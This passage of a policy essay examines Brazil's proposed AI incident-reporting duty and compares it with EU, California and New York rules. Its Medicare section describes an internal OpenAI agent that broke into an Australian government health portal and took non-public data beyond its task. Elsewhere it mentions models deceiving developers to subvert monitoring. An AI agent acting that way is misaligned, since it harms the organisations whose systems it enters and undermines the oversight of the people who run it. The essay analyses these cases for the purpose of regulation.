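Gomes rejected the amendment for the same reason he had given for keeping similar terms among the criteria for identifying new high-risk uses. He said the United Nations, Unesco and the G20 had already discussed information integrity at length, and that the G20 leaders had mentioned it in their final declaration. He also argued that algorithms that shape public debate should not improperly filter information.

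Marcos Rogério had a point about clarity. "Information integrity" may be clear enough for a G20 declaration but too vague for a duty that carries a R$50 million fine. It is hard to say when a chatbot's false answers about an election amount to a serious violation of information integrity, and Gomes did not offer a test. This matters particularly for social media companies because Article 42 covers systems at every level of risk, even though the same committee text took internet applications off the high-risk list.

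However, the amendment went much further than the vagueness objection justified, because it would have deleted the reference to fundamental rights, which was in the jurists' original list, along with the three newer terms. The bank's discriminatory credit score would then have matched none of the remaining examples, and the bank could have argued that it had nothing to report. Article 42 also addresses much of the concern about legal certainty, because companies do not have to report anything until a regulator has defined what counts as serious. Defining the three new terms more narrowly would have been better than deleting all four.

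Senators were still filing amendments on the day of the vote, according to the Senado Federal's record of the bill, so the article may have changed again. Lins reported that the Chamber of Deputies had no version of the reporting duty to vote on by 9 June 2026 because its rapporteur had not finished the report. If the deputies change the reporting duty, the bill must return to the Senate.

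## How does the reporting duty compare with later rules and debates on AI incidents?

While the Brazilian bill was pending in Congress, the European Union, California and New York passed laws that require AI companies to report serious incidents. All three set deadlines in days or hours, whereas Article 31 of the jurists' draft leaves the deadline to the competent authority. But they apply to far fewer companies than Article 31 does, and the two American laws also cover far fewer kinds of harm.

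The European Commission had already proposed a similar duty in its April 2021 draft of the AI Act, which required providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents within 15 days. The jurists probably knew this, because the memorandum that Senado Federal published refers to European regulatory plans when it explains the section on impact assessments. The harms listed in Article 31 are also close to those in the European proposal. The jurists widened the duty to cover operators and systems at every level of risk, but replaced the 15-day deadline with the "reasonable" time of Brazilian data protection law.

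### Article 31 beside the newer rules

The final European reporting duty is in the EU AI Act's *Article 73*. Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning the most capable models that can serve many purposes, have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. A voluntary code of practice sets reporting deadlines for companies that sign it. The Commission has also published a reporting template for these models, according to MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models*.

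California's SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) and New York's RAISE Act (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*) both apply to frontier developers, who train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Both define a "critical safety incident" in the same words.

| Rule | Who reports | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it | What must be published |
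|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jurists' draft, Article 31 | Providers and operators of any AI system | A serious security incident, with examples but no definition | A "reasonable" time, to be set by the authority | The competent authority | Nothing |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems on the EU market | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | The national market surveillance authority, which informs the Commission | Nothing |
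| EU code of practice | Signatories with general-purpose models that pose systemic risk | Serious incidents, including serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Nothing |
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers | Death or injury from loss of control or from tampering with a model's weights; harm from a catastrophic risk; some deception of the developer by a model | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services; urgent cases go to a suitable authority such as the police | A yearly anonymised summary from 2027 |
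| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier developers | The same as in California | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | An office in the Department of Financial Services; urgent cases as in California | A yearly anonymised summary from 2028 |

Both American laws define a catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The bank's discriminatory credit score and the hospital's missed tumours would fall far below that threshold, but Article 31 would arguably cover both.

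California's law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025). New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models* (2026). New York can fine developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue up to $1 million for a first failure to report and $3 million for later ones. Smaller frontier developers also have to report, but these fines don't apply to them.

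Article 73 of the EU AI Act has formally applied since 2 August 2026, but it probably has almost no practical effect yet. It binds only providers of high-risk systems, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules that define those systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Under the amended Act's *Article 113*, those rules start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. Article 73 is not among the postponed provisions, but it is hard to see how it could bind anyone before those rules apply.

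Under a further exemption, a provider that puts a design on the market before the new dates can keep selling it without the new obligations until it changes the design significantly. The Commission also missed the 2 August 2025 due date for its guidance on Article 73. The European Commission's *AI Act* (2025) announced a first draft on 26 September. So for now, few if any companies have to meet the precise reporting deadline in the European law.

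In 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, published a common reporting framework to make incident reports comparable across borders. It sets out categories for describing an incident, the harm it caused and the system involved. The framework creates no duty to report, but Brazil's authority could use it to decide what a report should contain, which Article 31 does not specify.

### The Medicare case

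On 19 June 2026 an AI agent from OpenAI broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages tabled in parliament. The internal agent lacked the usual safeguards of public models, and its task was to research medical spending. It failed to get non-public data from another health agency, then retrieved both public and non-public data from the Medicare portal.

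OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing past agent runs. On 10 September, 83 days after the breach, the company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. The email went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where staff first saw it about 36 hours later. The prime minister's office and national cybersecurity officials learned of the breach nine days after the email. OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence of access to patient records, personal information or credentials. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that the company had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*).

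Suppose the same thing had happened to a Brazilian health portal with the jurists' draft in force.

**Who would have to report?** OpenAI might not count as the agent's provider, because the agent was internal and not meant for the market or for a service. But the company would probably be an operator, since it was using the agent for its own benefit, and the draft has no exception for systems that stay inside the company that built them. The possible objection that a training or evaluation run is not "use" looks weak, because Article 1 covers development as well as use, and Article 41 keeps companies liable for harm they cause while testing systems in a regulatory sandbox.

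The health agency would have no duty under Article 31, because it neither supplied nor used the agent. If the agent had accessed personal data, the agency might have to report under the LGPD.

Jurisdiction is a bigger problem. Article 1 covers the development, implementation and use of AI "in Brazil". An agent running on American servers has arguably been used in Brazil if it enters a Brazilian portal, but the draft does not settle the point. A company with no staff or servers in Brazil would have a serious argument that the law does not apply to it.

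**Would the breach qualify?** The breach was certainly a security incident, even on the narrow data protection reading, because it compromised the confidentiality of someone else's non-public files. It is less clear whether it was serious. The agent did not endanger anyone's life, interrupt critical infrastructure or, as far as OpenAI could tell, obtain personal data. None of Article 31's four examples clearly fits. The examples are not exhaustive, so the authority could still treat an AI agent's break-in at a government health portal as serious, and it probably should. But OpenAI could reasonably have concluded in August that it had nothing to report.

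The separate duty to report unexpected risks to people's rights would probably not help, because it applies only once a system is on the market or in service and may cover only high-risk systems.

Article 31 would set no reporting deadline until the authority chose one. If the authority had copied the ANPD's limit of three working days, counted from 12 August, OpenAI would have had until 17 August. A 15-day limit would have expired on 27 August. Under either limit, the government would have learned of the breach at least two weeks earlier, but the weeks before OpenAI noticed it, which may have been the longer part of the delay, would have been no shorter. The logs that Article 20 requires might have shortened that period, but only if the agent counted as high-risk.

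The laws in the table would have been little better at requiring a report of this case, which did the most to put AI incident reporting on Australia's agenda. It would probably not have triggered a report under either American law. California's was already in force and covers models used only inside their developer, but nobody died or was injured, and the damage was nowhere near catastrophic. Article 73 covers only high-risk systems on the EU market. The code of practice comes closest because it lists serious cybersecurity breaches, but it is European and the portal was Australian.

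Australia's Albanese government published 18 recommendations from a rapid review on 10 November and accepted all of them. One is to consider "mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", including for misaligned behaviour, in which a system acts against its developer's intentions, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). The government has therefore agreed only to consider mandatory reporting, although the headline of The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026) presents it as a decision. The government also plans a dedicated regulator and "significant penalties", as Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports, and intends to introduce legislation in 2027.

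### Should near misses count?

A duty limited to actual harm is easier to apply because an inspector can check whether a death or a power cut happened, whereas judging a near miss means guessing what might have happened. Developers also provoke bad behaviour on purpose to find faults before release, and a duty to report every bad result would discourage them from looking. Such a duty could also produce a large number of reports. OpenAI's review covered "billions" of training and evaluation runs, and if one run in a million went wrong, a billion runs would generate 1,000 reports.

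However, a report that comes only after people have died is too late to protect them, and events that did no damage may provide the most useful warnings. The 2021 European proposal covered incidents that might have led to serious harm, but the final Act covers only those that did, directly or indirectly. California and New York make one exception to their focus on harm. A developer must report a model that deceives it to subvert its controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This category is sensible, but requiring a materially higher catastrophic risk makes it very narrow.

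Article 31 expressly counts near misses only when they endanger people. A better test would be where the behaviour happened. If a system enters someone else's computers without permission, its developer should report the intrusion even if it did no damage. This test would cover the Medicare breach and leave out failures that stayed within the developer's own test environment. It would also be easier to apply than a test based on how much worse things could have been.

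### Who should report, and to whom?

California and New York require only developers to report, although members of the public may also do so. This has clear advantages, since the developer understands the model, can see problems across many customers and can usually fix them. It also means that a small business using a chatbot does not need to learn another set of rules. But the developer may be the last to learn of a problem; in the earlier example, the hospital sees the missed tumours first.

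The EU has a reasonable compromise. The provider files the report, but organisations that use a high-risk system must tell the provider when they identify a serious incident. Under Article 73, the 15-day reporting period can start when the user becomes aware of the incident, so the provider has a reason to get customers to contact it quickly. Article 31 of the jurists' draft has no such link between providers and users, though the Senate committee's text adds one for unexpected risks.

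Deciding who should receive reports is harder. Like the Senate committee, the EU leaves much to specialist regulators. Under Article 73, for example, a provider of AI medical devices reports only breaches of fundamental rights, because other rules already cover physical harm. The drawback is that companies may have to work out which report goes to which authority.

Lawmakers have started to reduce that burden. The EU's 2026 amendments give the AI Office sole supervision of most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. Linklaters' *EU Digital Omnibus* describes a separate proposal to create a single entry point for reports of incidents and cyberattacks. California and New York can each accept reports made under an equivalent federal rule, though New York must also receive a copy. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that New York's separate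 standard is in tension with the Trump administration's wish for one federal law.

The Medicare emails are good evidence for a single entry point for incident reports. OpenAI contacted the agency it had affected, but through an inbox that staff checked once a day, and its message described a "security vulnerability". A named AI authority with a standard form would probably have passed the news to the right officials sooner. California's form, for instance, must include a question about whether an incident involved internal use of a model. Brazil could have one entry point and still let the central bank or a health regulator investigate. The jurists' single authority was better suited to this arrangement than the committee's division of reports between sectors.

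### How fixed should the deadline be?

The argument for flexibility is that early reports are often wrong. A company that has just found a breach may not know what its system did or whom it affected, and the staff who could find out would also have to write the report. Bias in a credit score can also take months to establish, while a failing water network needs attention within hours.

But the newer laws deal with most of this while keeping fixed deadlines. Article 73 allows an incomplete first report, and both American laws let developers amend theirs. The EU also shortens its deadline for the worst incidents. If companies can correct their reports later, a "reasonable time" standard mainly benefits those that would rather wait.

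The starting point of a reporting deadline matters as much as its length. California's deadline runs from when the developer discovers the incident. New York's runs from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. The reasonable-belief trigger prevents a company from postponing the deadline by delaying its conclusion. Brazil's authority could adopt that wording and require a short first report within a few days.

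### Should the public see the reports?

Companies will probably admit more if their reports stay confidential. A published report can also help attackers if the weakness it describes has not been fixed, and it may reveal trade secrets. California and New York therefore exempt incident reports from their public records laws and publish only anonymised summaries.

These summaries may not be very useful. Few companies train models above the 10²⁶ threshold, so an official will have to leave out a lot of detail to keep them anonymous. A yearly summary also comes too late for a hospital deciding whether to keep using a system. Secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to judge whether the authority acted on the reports. California does at least protect whistleblowers, which gives employees some way to report an incident that their company conceals.

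OpenAI has published a list of incidents involving its agents, though no reporting duty required it to. A list of individual cases gives the public more detail than an anonymised total would. But OpenAI decides which cases to publish and when, so readers cannot tell how many it left out. A competitor that publishes nothing may also look safer than it is.

The most sensible arrangement is probably a confidential report first, then a public account once the affected organisation has fixed the weakness. The authority could name the system and the harm while withholding technical details.

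Victims should not have to wait for that account. None of the rules in the table requires a company to tell the people or organisations it has harmed, and California's list of bodies that may receive a copy of a report does not include foreign governments. Even if SB 53 had required OpenAI to report the Medicare breach in August, the company could have complied without telling Australia.
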